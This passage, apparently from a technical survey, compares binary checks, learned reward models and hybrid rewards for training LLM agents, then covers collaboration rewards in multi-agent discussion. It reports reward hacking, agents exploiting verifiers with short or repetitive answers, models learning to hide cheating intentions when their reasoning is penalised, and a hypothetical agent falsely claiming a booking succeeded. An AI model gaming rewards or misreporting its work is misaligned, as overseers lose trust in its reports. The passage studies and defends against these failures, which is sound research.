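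A language model can help find reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an LLM judge was very good at spotting clear cases in code, and that hidden tests added little. Subtle cases are much harder to detect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a detector did better when it compared ten attempts at once, but its accuracy on the subtlest hacks stayed between 0 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

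The agent's written reasoning can also reveal a plan to cheat, sometimes explicitly. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns against penalising such thoughts during training. When OpenAI tried it, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intentions, so reasoning that is used to set the reward can't also be safely relied on to detect cheating.

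## Choosing between a binary check and a learned score, and combining them

A binary check gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure. A learned score can distinguish them, but an error in one attempt's score distorts the training signal for every attempt in the group. Both problems are easy to calculate in the booking example.

### The four booking attempts under each score

Suppose attempts A, B, C and D form one GRPO group, and a reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. For the last two columns, suppose instead that the reward model gives D 0.8 because it treats D's false claim that the booking has moved as true.

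| Attempt | Database check | Advantage | Learned score | Advantage | Learned score, D believed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful success | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.37 | 0.9 | +1.17 |
| B: lucky success | 1 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.34 | 0.6 | −0.39 |
| C: careful failure | 0 | −1.00 | 0.4 | −0.34 | 0.4 | −1.43 |
| D: false claim | 0 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −1.37 | 0.8 | +0.65 |

With the check, training reinforces the lucky success B as strongly as the careful success A, and discourages the near miss C as strongly as the lie D. The accurate learned scores separate all four. But when the reward model wrongly gives D a score of 0.8, training reinforces D and discourages C. It also discourages B, even though B succeeded, because D's score raises the group's average above B's score.

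Now suppose that all four attempts fail, two like C and two like D. The check gives each of them 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. If a learned model instead scores each attempt like C at 0.4 and each attempt like D at 0.1, their advantages are +1 and −1. The policy then learns to check the fare rules instead of lying, even though it has never moved a booking.

The learned score can produce nonzero advantages even when no attempt is better than the others. If four equally useless attempts score 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Tiny, meaningless differences can therefore affect training as much as large, real ones.

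### What the choice depends on

The first consideration is whether anyone can state the right result in advance, because a binary check needs a reference or a test. Even with a reference, the check can still be poor. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared several scorers on 750 answers to 250 maths problems whose solutions are hard to verify. The last column shows $J$, calculated from each scorer's error rates.

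| Scorer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based: math_verify, as included in the training program verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Rule-based: the Math-Verify library's own functions | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Rule-based: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
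| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The best rule-based checker beat the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, at every threshold, but the reward model beat the other two rule-based checkers. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test mentioned earlier, but Gupta and Joshi note that those answers were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes.

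A binary check works best on tasks that the policy solves only some of the time. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 66% chance of containing no success. A group of 32 would cut this to 19%, but it requires four times as many attempts.

Some of those failures may be correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on difficult maths problems. Early in training, a rule-based checker rejected every attempt at about 50% of the problems, but when language models rechecked the answers, only about 35% of the problems had no correct attempt. For the other 15% or so, a better checker would have restored the training signal without any graded score.

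On long tasks, a single pass/fail mark is less informative, but learned scores are also less reliable, as the results on Plan-RewardBench showed. This is a reason to use partial credit that a program can compute, where the task allows it.

A checker costs a lot to build but little to run, while a judge costs money on every attempt. DRACO's judge cost about $18 per training task. If an engineer could write a good check for less than that per task, it would pay for itself in one run. A smaller judge costs less but often makes more mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe coding experiments by Plesner in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

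Finally, a judge's false rejections usually just slow learning, but a policy can learn to exploit the judge's false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave judges single symbols and generic opening phrases instead of answers. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6%, and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The danger is greatest in training. If a developer only uses the judge to pick the best of a few finished attempts, the policy has no chance to learn to exploit it.

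### Partial credit from a program

A program can often measure how far an attempt got. In T1, Yang and colleagues reward each attempt with the number of test assertions it passes, on a scale that stays fixed during training. An attempt that passes 15 of 20 assertions earns more than one that passes all 5 on a smaller task. GRPO would remove this difference between tasks because it compares each attempt with a group average. T1 uses a predicted reward instead of that average, so harder tasks have more influence on training.

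Counting the assertions an agent passes requires tests that report each one separately. One public collection of 14,601 tasks reports only pass or fail, so Yang and colleagues couldn't use it for counting. They built their own collection of 15,000 tasks and found that the tests reported assertions separately for 93% of a sample of tasks. They also removed tasks whose tests were too weak to confirm that the agent had achieved the goal, because an agent could pass easy assertions without achieving it.

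On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 49.4% before reinforcement learning to 64.0% after it, a gain of about 13 tasks. This comparison measures the effect of the whole training method, not of counting assertions alone.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, measure progress more directly by building each task backwards. A program first creates a complete, correct set of data, such as a retailer's customers, products and sales. It then damages a copy in known ways and gives that copy to the agent to repair. Because the program knows the correct result of every stage, it can score the agent's files after each turn. The progress score $\Phi$ is a weighted average over the stages, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

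$$R = \text{pass} + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where "pass" is 1 if the agent submits work that passes the final check and 0 otherwise, and $s_T$ is the final state of the files. A stage can't earn more credit than any stage it depends on, so a neat report built on unrepaired data earns little. Hu and colleagues also tested each task with 14 attempts to game the score, and kept the task only if all 14 earned zero progress.

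In one group of eight attempts, two agents submitted incomplete work and six submitted nothing. One of those six had finished the task but ran out of room before submitting. A pass/fail reward gives all eight attempts 0, whereas the progress score ranks them.

A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so a failure never scores higher than a success. But progress rewards can still favour an approach that never passes over one that sometimes does. An approach that always completes 80% of the work without passing earns 0.20, while one that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.125 on average. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the progress bonus deliberately changes what the agent is trained to achieve, unlike the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell.

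Their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of the tasks in a computing and maths benchmark at least once in five tries, 65% more than it solved before training. On part of Terminal-Bench 4.0, its single-try success rate rose by 150%. As with T1, these gains combine the effects of the reward and the new training tasks.

Neither method would distinguish C from D in the booking example, because both attempts leave the airline's database unchanged. This kind of partial credit helps only when progress leaves something behind that a program can inspect.

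Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use the parts of a checker for a different purpose. They keep the final reward and trace each part of the check to the actions that affected it. In attempt A, for example, the check that the booking moved leads back to the call that moved it. For a successful attempt, the program looks for a small set of conditions whose removal would lower the score. For a failed one, it looks for conditions whose repair would raise it. The actions linked to those conditions get a correction:

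$$A_t = A_{\text{attempt}} + \lambda\,\text{clip}(A_{\text{trace}}, -c, c)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $c$ limits its size. If the program can't find a reliable link, it makes no correction. The separate parts must also reproduce the original checker's score on test attempts before training can use them.

With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, VICT succeeded on 91.0% of ALFWorld household tasks and 81.7% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for ordinary GRPO. The best rival methods for crediting steps scored 87.0% and 74.7%. However, VICT makes no correction when an attempt's advantage is zero, so it doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails.

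### Combining a check with a second score

A second model can correct a rule-based checker that wrongly rejects correct answers. TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, checks only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects, and can overturn the rejection. Xu, Li and their co-workers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems known to cause false rejections. On HardVerify-Math, a set of problems with hard-to-verify answers, the model trained with TinyV scored 68.7%, compared with 58.6% for the model trained with the checker alone. Their averages on three ordinary maths benchmarks were nearly the same, at 49.7% and 49.5% respectively. TinyV added only 6% overhead to training.

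Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that appeals to TinyV lowered scores on three of four models. A possible explanation is that appeals remove some false negatives but add false positives. Suppose that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and rejects a share $n$ of right ones. If the second model rescues a share $r$ of those rejected right answers and accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the change in $J$ is

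$$\Delta J = nr - f.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, appeals raise $J$ by 0.14 when the checker rejects 30% of right answers, but lower it by 0.06 when the checker rejects only 5%. So appeals are more likely to help on problems chosen because the checker had rejected right answers to them, like those in the TinyV experiment.

Another approach is to add softer scores while giving correctness the most weight. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, trained models to turn a user's request into tool calls, using the reward

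$$R = 3R_{\text{check}} + R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{detail}}.$$

$R_{\text{check}}$ is 1 only if the output has the right format and the calls exactly match the reference. $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ measures how much the agent's reasoning raises another model's success rate on the same request. $R_{\text{detail}}$ compares the reasoning about each argument of a correct call with a reference explanation.

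Cheng and colleagues describe the check as a "hard gate", but an attempt that fails it can still earn credit for its reasoning. The weight of 3 prevents the softer scores, even combined, from raising a failed attempt above a successful one, because each can differ by at most 1 between two attempts at the same request.

On BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B scored 72.2 with R2IF and 64.3 with the binary reward alone. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 1.5 points, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored lower with R2IF (54.4) than with the binary reward (56.7). The paper's headline gain of 34.6 points for Llama is measured against the untrained model.

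R2IF also starts by imitating worked examples. Without that step, Llama scored 66.0 on BFCL and 67.3 on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. With the binary reward, it scored 64.3 and 69.8. The paper describes the binary baseline as GRPO with only the binary reward. If that baseline also skipped the imitation step, the softer scores helped on BFCL and hurt on ACEBench, and much of R2IF's reported gain over the binary reward came from imitation.

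HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, uses the check to separate right attempts from wrong ones and a reward model to rank attempts within each set. Let $u$ be an attempt's learned score, rescaled so that the lowest score in its set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the check rejects the attempt,} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the check accepts it.} \end{cases}$$

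The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep the learned score's influence small. If both are 0.05 and the reward model scores D highly because of its false claim, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1.05, 0.95, −0.05 and 0.05. Their advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −1.09 and −0.90. D still ranks above C, but its advantage is negative, so training discourages it instead of reinforcing it.

Tao and colleagues tested HERO on maths problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, using AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

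| Training answers | Test answers | Reward model only | Rule-based check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

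HERO scored highest in every row. Most of its gain on easy-to-verify tests came from grading the wrong answers, which alone gave a score of 61.4 after training on easy-to-verify answers. A reward model ten times larger made little difference. The paper's text and table describe the baseline differently, so it is unclear whether it used the stronger or the weaker version of math_verify.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight that is larger when the learned scores vary more. Under the usual GRPO formula, this weight would cancel out, because dividing by the spread of a problem's rewards removes any multiplier they all share. The weight's reported gains are 1.2 points on easy-to-verify tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math, so they either depend on a different version of the formula or are due to chance.

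The same division weakens HERO's protection when every attempt fails. The rewards then all lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO scales them up to full-sized advantages. Suppose a failed group has two attempts like C and two like D, and the reward model scores D higher because of its false claim. Each D would then get an advantage of +1, the same as without the check.

Agrawal's remedy has a similar weakness. It uses a step scorer only when every attempt in a group has failed, but in those groups the policy learns from the step scorer alone.

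Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, avoid the stretching by not dividing by the spread. They train an agent to take notes while it reads a long set of documents, and score each update by how much more of the correct answer the notes contain. They compute separate advantages for the final answer and for each step, then mix them:

$$A_t = \alpha A_{\text{outcome}} + (1-\alpha) A_{\text{step},t}$$

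Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Every attempt reads the same document at the same step, so comparing steps across attempts is fair. With 6,400 documents, the agent answered 80.8% of questions correctly, compared with 75.8% for an earlier note-taking agent. The new agent could also look up its old notes, so the gain may not come entirely from the reward.

A second score can come from fixed rules instead of a trained model. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to check an agent's intermediate work. For question answering, the rules check whether quoted evidence appears in the source. For code, they rerun the agent's own tests, and for maths, they check the arithmetic. In the booking example, a similar rule could catch D's false claim by comparing it with the record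 of tool calls.

The process score $P$ and the outcome score $E$ both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$R = wE + (1-w)P.$$

Training uses only the outcome ($w = 1$) for the first 50 updates. After that, the program picks a random $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group. When $w$ is below 0.5, a wrong answer with perfect intermediate work can score higher than a right answer with poor intermediate work, which can't happen in HERO or R2IF.

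On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, Qwen3.5-4B answered 60.2% correctly after training with the rules added to the outcome reward. It scored 57.7% after training on the outcome reward alone, and 58.3% when process scores from an LLM judge replaced the rules. Training on process scores alone gave only 47.3%, compared with 46.8% for the untrained model, even though those scores used the correct evidence as a reference. The judge worked slightly better than the rules on visual maths problems, where the rules couldn't measure whether the agent had understood the picture. All the tasks were fairly short.

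### Penalising misplaced confidence

A checker can also provide a graded reward if the agent states how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT call this method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The agent gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, as written out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is

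$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the result. Suppose the agent states confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 in its four booking attempts. The rewards are about 1.00, 0.99, −0.04 and −0.81, and the advantages are +0.94, +0.93, −0.43 and −1.44. C and D both failed, but D gets a lower reward because the agent was more confident in it, so the reward separates them without a reward model.

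The formula encourages honest confidence because, as in reward-model training, the average squared error is lowest when the stated number is the true probability. An agent with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it states 0.7, but 0.40 if it states 1. An honest agent with probability $\pi$ of being right earns $\pi^2$ on average, so it also gains by becoming more accurate.

Some confidence penalties can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest agent with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, but it could score 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because an honest agent's average score is $\pi^2$, where $\pi$ is its chance of being right, and $\pi^2$ is never negative. Doubling the Brier penalty would bring the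 problem back for answers with less than a 50% chance of being right.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with separate classifiers trained to estimate confidence afterwards. RLCR had the best calibration and kept accuracy high, including on unfamiliar kinds of question, while ordinary training made calibration worse. The experiments used question answering, so the benefit for long agent tasks is uncertain. The reward also depends only on the stated number, so D could report low confidence to the training program while still telling the customer that the booking had moved.

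### A procedure for choosing

1. **Start with a check if anyone can define the right result.** Measure its error rates on the policy's own attempts, and repair formatting rules and weak tests before adding a model.

2. **Add an appeal only if it raises $J$.** Use labelled samples of rejected attempts to estimate how many right ones the second model rescues and how many wrong ones it lets through.

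3. **Count the groups in which every attempt gets the same mark.** If most groups contain both successes and failures, train on the check alone first. If most groups succeed completely, use harder tasks.

4. **If most groups fail completely, look for progress that a program can measure.** Assertions and completed stages are good candidates. Easier tasks may also help. If the attempts contain successes but training can't tell which steps mattered, trace the check back to the actions.

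5. **Add a learned score for differences that no program can measure.** Limit its influence so that no wrong attempt can outscore a right one. Before using it on failed groups, test it on attempts that make false claims like D's, and don't let GRPO magnify tiny differences.

6. **If no check is possible, use a learned score with regular human grading.** Stop training if the learned score keeps rising while the human grades don't. For tasks where a mistake could do serious harm, use the score to pick attempts for human review instead of training on it.

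7. **If users need to know how sure the agent is, add a confidence penalty to the check.** Test accuracy and calibration separately, because either can improve without the other.

8. **Compare every addition with the simpler reward.** Use the same starting model, tasks and number of attempts, and repeat the runs. Keep the addition only if the gain is larger than the variation between runs and justifies the cost.

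## Adding the quality of collaboration to the score

Suppose two agents share the booking task. The first reads the fare rules, and the second finds a flight and takes the payment. The first correctly reports that the ticket allows changes for a fee, but the payment fails, so the database check gives the team a 0. If both agents receive that score, training discourages the accurate report as well as the failed payment.

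In another attempt, the second agent does all the work and succeeds, while the first replies "sounds good" to every message. Both agents get a 1, so training reinforces the first agent's idleness.

Scoring single steps doesn't fully solve this problem, because a message to a teammate doesn't directly affect the booking. Its value depends on what the teammate already knew and does next. Several methods therefore directly reward a message's effect on the teammate.

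### Collaboration that a program can observe

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, mention several known failures of agent teams. Agents withhold useful findings, go ahead without asking for clarification, ignore their teammates, or give up a right answer because the majority disagrees. The opposite behaviours leave signs in the record of a discussion:

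| Behaviour | Sign in the record |
|---|---|
| Correcting others | A teammate's wrong answer becomes right after it reads the message |
| Accepting correction | An agent replaces its wrong answer after reading a right one |
| Sharing what others lack | A message contains a relevant fact that its readers didn't have |
| Asking for what is missing | A request names a fact that the agent needs and a teammate has |

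All four signs concern what agents know or answer, and none depends on tone. "Great point, I agree" leaves the team where it was.

### Rewarding an answer for what follows it

Park and colleagues' method, MAPORL, trains agents through discussion. Each agent first answers the question alone, then in every later turn reads all the earlier answers and writes a new one. A majority vote decides the team's final answer. A trained verifier scores every answer, so the reward for one answer can include the scores of later ones.

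Let $V_{ta}$ be the verifier's score for agent $a$'s answer in turn $t$, and let $\bar V_{t'}$ be the average score of all the agents' answers in a later turn $t'$. With $T$ turns and a discount $\gamma$, the "influence-aware" reward is the expected value of

$$R_{ta} = \frac{V_{ta} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\bar V_{t'}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}}.$$

In an example with two agents, three turns and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), one agent's first answer scores 0.3. The second-turn answers score 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7, and the third-turn answers both score 0.9. The reward for that first answer is $(0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63$, about twice its own score. With $\gamma = 0.5$, later turns count for less and the reward falls to 0.5.

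This scoring gives credit to a wrong answer that starts a useful discussion, but an agent that contributes nothing useful can earn nearly as much. If the other agent's first answer scored 0.1 and nobody used it, that agent's reward would still be $(0.1 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.57$. Training can distinguish helpful answers from unused ones only over many discussions, in which helpful answers should tend to come before larger improvements.

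### Why the agents train together

Park and colleagues train all the agents at once, because whether collaboration is worthwhile for one agent depends on the others. They illustrate this with a two-turn game. An agent that works independently earns $R_{\text{ind}}$ in a turn, while one that collaborates, for example by offering a partial idea, earns a smaller amount, $R_{\text{col}}$. If both collaborate in the first turn, each earns a larger amount, $R_{\text{syn}}$, in the second. An agent whose partner collaborates with probability $\pi$ should collaborate if

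$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}.$$

The left side is the expected gain in the second turn, and the right side is the reward given up in the first. If $R_{\text{syn}} = 1$, $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.5$ and $R_{\text{col}} = 0.3$, the partner must collaborate at least 40% of the time for collaborating to be worthwhile. An agent that trains beside a fixed partner who rarely collaborates will therefore learn to work alone.

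When both agents learn, and training keeps a small amount of randomness in their choices, they settle on collaboration if

$$R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}.$$

This is the earlier condition with $\pi = \tfrac12$, so collaboration must be worthwhile even if the partner is as likely to refuse as to join in. The formula comes from the paper's proof. The paper's main text swaps $R_{\text{ind}}$ and $R_{\text{col}}$, which can reverse the prediction. If $R_{\text{col}}$ falls to 0.2 in the example, the correct threshold is 1.1 and the agents work alone, but the main text's condition predicts collaboration.

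### Results of training through discussion

Park and colleagues trained pairs of agents based on Phi-3-mini over three turns, then tested teams of three. They left the first answers untrained so that any gain would come from the discussion. On GSM8K questions with no discussion to read, the trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1%, compared with 60.9% for the original model, so they hadn't simply become better at maths.

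The ability to discuss also carried over to a different kind of task. The table shows the percentage of right answers after each turn.

| Trained on | Tested on | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | GSM8K (maths) | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| ANLI | GSM8K (maths) | Trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| – | ANLI (inference from text) | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
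| GSM8K | ANLI (inference from text) | Trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

The trained teams finished 8.0 and 3.9 points ahead of the untrained ones, partly because the untrained teams got worse in the third turn. A fairer comparison is with a vote on the first answers, which requires no discussion. Compared with that vote, the discussion added 4.3 and 2.5 points.

The agents' prompts also include the verifier's score for every earlier answer, so the agents may have partly learned to follow the highest score, which wouldn't help a team without a verifier. That can't be the whole explanation, though. In one published discussion about a serum that makes people grow extra limbs, all three agents gave wrong first answers. Two had correctly worked out that there would be five arms and three legs but failed to add the numbers. In the next turn all three answered 8, which they couldn't have copied from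 an earlier answer.

Training a model to imitate good discussions did not give it the same ability. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 discussions with untrained models, selected the best 1,280, and fine-tuned a model on them. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 11.1 points lower than the original model's in the second turn and 11.4 points lower in the third.

### Extra rewards for correction and persuasion

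Park and colleagues also tried adding bonuses and penalties for changes between turns. The size of these bonuses and penalties depends on the constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ for an agent's own revisions, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ for its influence on others.

| Change | If the majority was right before the change | If the majority was wrong before the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer goes from wrong to right | $+\alpha_1$ | $+\alpha_0$ |
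| The agent's answer goes from right to wrong | $-\alpha_1$ | $-\alpha_0$ |

| Change | If the agent was right before the change | If the agent was wrong before the change |
|---|---|---|
| The majority goes from wrong to right | $+\beta_1$ | $+\beta_0$ |
| The majority goes from right to wrong | $-\beta_1$ | $-\beta_0$ |

The parameter $\alpha_1$ rewards accepting correction, $\alpha_0$ rewards finding the right answer when most others are wrong, and $\beta_1$ rewards persuading others of a right answer. The least obvious, $\beta_0$, rewards a wrong answer that might still have contained something useful.

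The researchers measured the effects as the share of changes from wrong to right minus the share of changes from right to wrong, calculated separately for each column of the tables above. The paper's results tables swap the labels of the two measures, and its text sometimes follows the wrong labels. The figures below follow the definitions.

In cases where the majority was right, setting $\alpha_1$ to 2 raised the net share of corrections from 17.6% to 19.2%. The improvement came from agents abandoning a right answer less often, in 2.7% of cases instead of 5.3%. The share of answers that went from wrong to right fell slightly, from 22.9% to 21.9%.

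The other three constants made little difference:

- **$\alpha_0$:** The paper reports a 2.57% improvement, but it uses a baseline of 0.0661, whereas the table's own columns give 0.0681. With that baseline, the measure fell very slightly, to 0.0678.
- **$\beta_1$:** The paper reports a small decline. Its own measure for $\beta_1$ in fact rose from 0.0151 to 0.0161, assuming that one entry in the table has a misplaced decimal point.
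- **$\beta_0$:** The measure rose from −0.0227 to −0.0199, an improvement of 12% and not the reported 17.2%.

The last two changes are only 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. These tests also used two-turn discussions, in which $\beta$ can affect only the first answers. If the researchers left first answers untrained here too, $\beta$ had no effect and the differences are noise. In three-turn discussions, setting all four constants to 1 or 2 improved accuracy, but Park and colleagues call the gain relatively modest.

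### Improvement without staged mistakes

An agent has to be wrong before it can improve, so a reward for improvement can encourage deliberate mistakes. If the reward were the change in an answer's score, an agent that started wrong and then corrected itself would get 1, while an agent that was right from the start would get 0.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, reduce this problem by averaging the improvement with the new score. If $s_t$ is the score of an agent's answer after round $t$, the reward is

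$$r_t = \tfrac12\big[(s_t - s_{t-1}) + s_t\big].$$

When answers are either right or wrong, an agent earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.5 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong, and −0.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. An agent that alternates between right and wrong averages 0.25 per round, less than an agent that stays right.

An agent can still earn more reward by starting with a mistake. Over three rounds, an agent that is right throughout earns 1.5, while one that starts wrong and corrects itself in the first round earns $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$. A developer who trains agents on this reward can remove the advantage by adding the initial answer's score, $s_0$, to the total. The first agent then earns 2.5 and the second still earns 2.

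Choi and colleagues didn't need this protection because they didn't train the language models. They used the reward to train MACE, a small program that selects which teammate each agent should consult next. MACE estimates the reward from each choice and adds a bonus for choices it has little data on, so that it keeps trying unfamiliar teammates.

In one test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one of ten passages, only two of which contained evidence for the question. After five rounds, the agents gave exactly the right answer 31.3% of the time with MACE, compared with 22.6% when they chose their own teammates. On new questions, with MACE no longer learning, the gap was smaller, at 26.9% compared with 24.3%.

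A simpler test shows why the agents needed help deciding whom to ask, which is a separate skill from deciding what to ask. Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly chose between one peer that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 40% of the time. In half of the runs, it was still choosing the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. It never did this when a calculator supplied scores that balanced past success against uncertainty.

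The improvement reward has the same weakness as the influence-aware reward, because it credits the consulted teammate with any improvement. The agent may instead have noticed its own mistake while rereading, as happened with some of the critiques in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

MAPORL limits staged mistakes in a different way. Each agent has separate trainable weights for each turn, and the $\alpha$ bonus for a correction goes to the revised answer, not to the earlier wrong one. But $\beta_0$ rewards the earlier answer. If $\beta_0$ is 2 and $\beta_1$ is 0, an agent that is wrong just before the majority becomes right earns a bonus of 2, while one that is right earns none. The verifier's score never exceeds 1, so the bonus can outweigh correctness. Setting $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to the same value removes this incentive to be wrong. The agents also exploited the verifier in more ordinary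 ways, such as giving very short answers and repeating words, and Park and colleagues added penalties for these.

### Measuring a message in bits

The methods so far measure whether answers improve afterward. Chen and colleagues instead calculate a message's value when an agent sends it. Their method, CoSIR, trains agents in a game where a program tracks every relevant fact and which agents have it.

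In each game, a team of two to four agents must choose the best of four options. Each option is rated −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, such as safety, and the option with the highest total is best. No agent sees all the ratings. In some games, the ratings that everyone can see favour a wrong option, so the team can find the right one only by sharing private ratings.

A program calculates how likely each option is to be best, given what an agent knows. In effect, it considers every complete table that fits the agent's ratings and counts how often each option wins. With only two options, A and B, and one rating each, six tables have no tie. A wins in three of them, so its probability is ½. If an agent learns that A's rating is +1, it can rule out every table in which B wins, and A's probability rises to 1. Learning that A's rating is 0 would leave the probability at ½, so that fact would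 be worth nothing by itself, even though it is true and new.

Let $K_i$ be what agent $i$ knows and $y^*$ the best option. The team surprisal is

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i).$$

An agent contributes 2 bits if its information gives the right option a probability of ¼, 1 bit if the probability is ½, and 0 bits if the right option is certain. These are the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign given the agent's information, which may differ from what the language model concludes.

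The program scores sharing by how much a message lowers the team surprisal. A message that raises the probability of the right option from ¼ to ½ for two listeners lowers it by 2 bits. The program multiplies this by 0.7, because a listener misses a message 30% of the time, and subtracts 0.01 for each rating stated, so a message with one rating earns 1.39. If both listeners already know the rating, the speaker gets −0.01. The speaker also loses only 0.01 for a true rating that temporarily points away from the right option, so agents have little reason to hide inconvenient facts.

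A question adds no information by itself, so the program scores it by how much a truthful reply would lower the surprisal of every agent except the one replying. It caps this value at 2 bits and multiplies it by the probability that the agent with the answer will get another turn. An agent loses 0.10 for asking for a rating that it already has or that nobody has. An agent gets credit for a good question even if nobody replies, but an agent that ignores a question it could answer loses 0.10 each time.

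At certain points, agents privately choose an option and calculate each option's total from the ratings they know. The reward for using information is the probability of the chosen option plus the share of totals that are correct. An agent that chooses an option with a probability of 0.8 and gets three of the four totals right earns $0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55$. The program doesn't compare the choice with the true answer, so an agent can earn a high reward for reasoning well from misleading evidence.

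CoSIR gives a positive reward only for a correct rating that the speaker read in its briefing or received from a teammate. Otherwise, an agent could gain reward by inventing ratings that happened to favour the right option. The speaker gets no positive reward for a lucky guess and still loses 0.01. It loses another 0.04 for a fabricated rating, plus a larger amount if the rating misleads the listeners. It loses 0.01 for repeating a teammate's false report, since it didn't invent the report.

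At each turn, the policy writes 16 possible messages. The program scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. Rewards for sharing apply only to the words that state each rating. In the booking example, an accurate report would therefore keep its reward even though the payment failed, and a message like "sounds good" would earn no sharing reward even if the team succeeded.

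### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Chen and colleagues trained three small models in the rating game and tested them on seven other tasks. They compared CoSIR with training in the same game that scored only the team's final result. The table gives average scores in per cent over four test runs.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, outcome only | Qwen3-8B, CoSIR | Qwen3-4B, outcome only | Qwen3-4B, CoSIR | Gemma-3-4B, outcome only | Gemma-3-4B, CoSIR |
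|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench (decisions from private facts) | 67.3 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| SILO-BENCH (calculations on divided data) | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 73.8 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| SplitQA (facts from separate documents) | 57.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 57.9 | 17.9 | 28.2 |
| MathChat (maths through conversation) | 79.6 | 82.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
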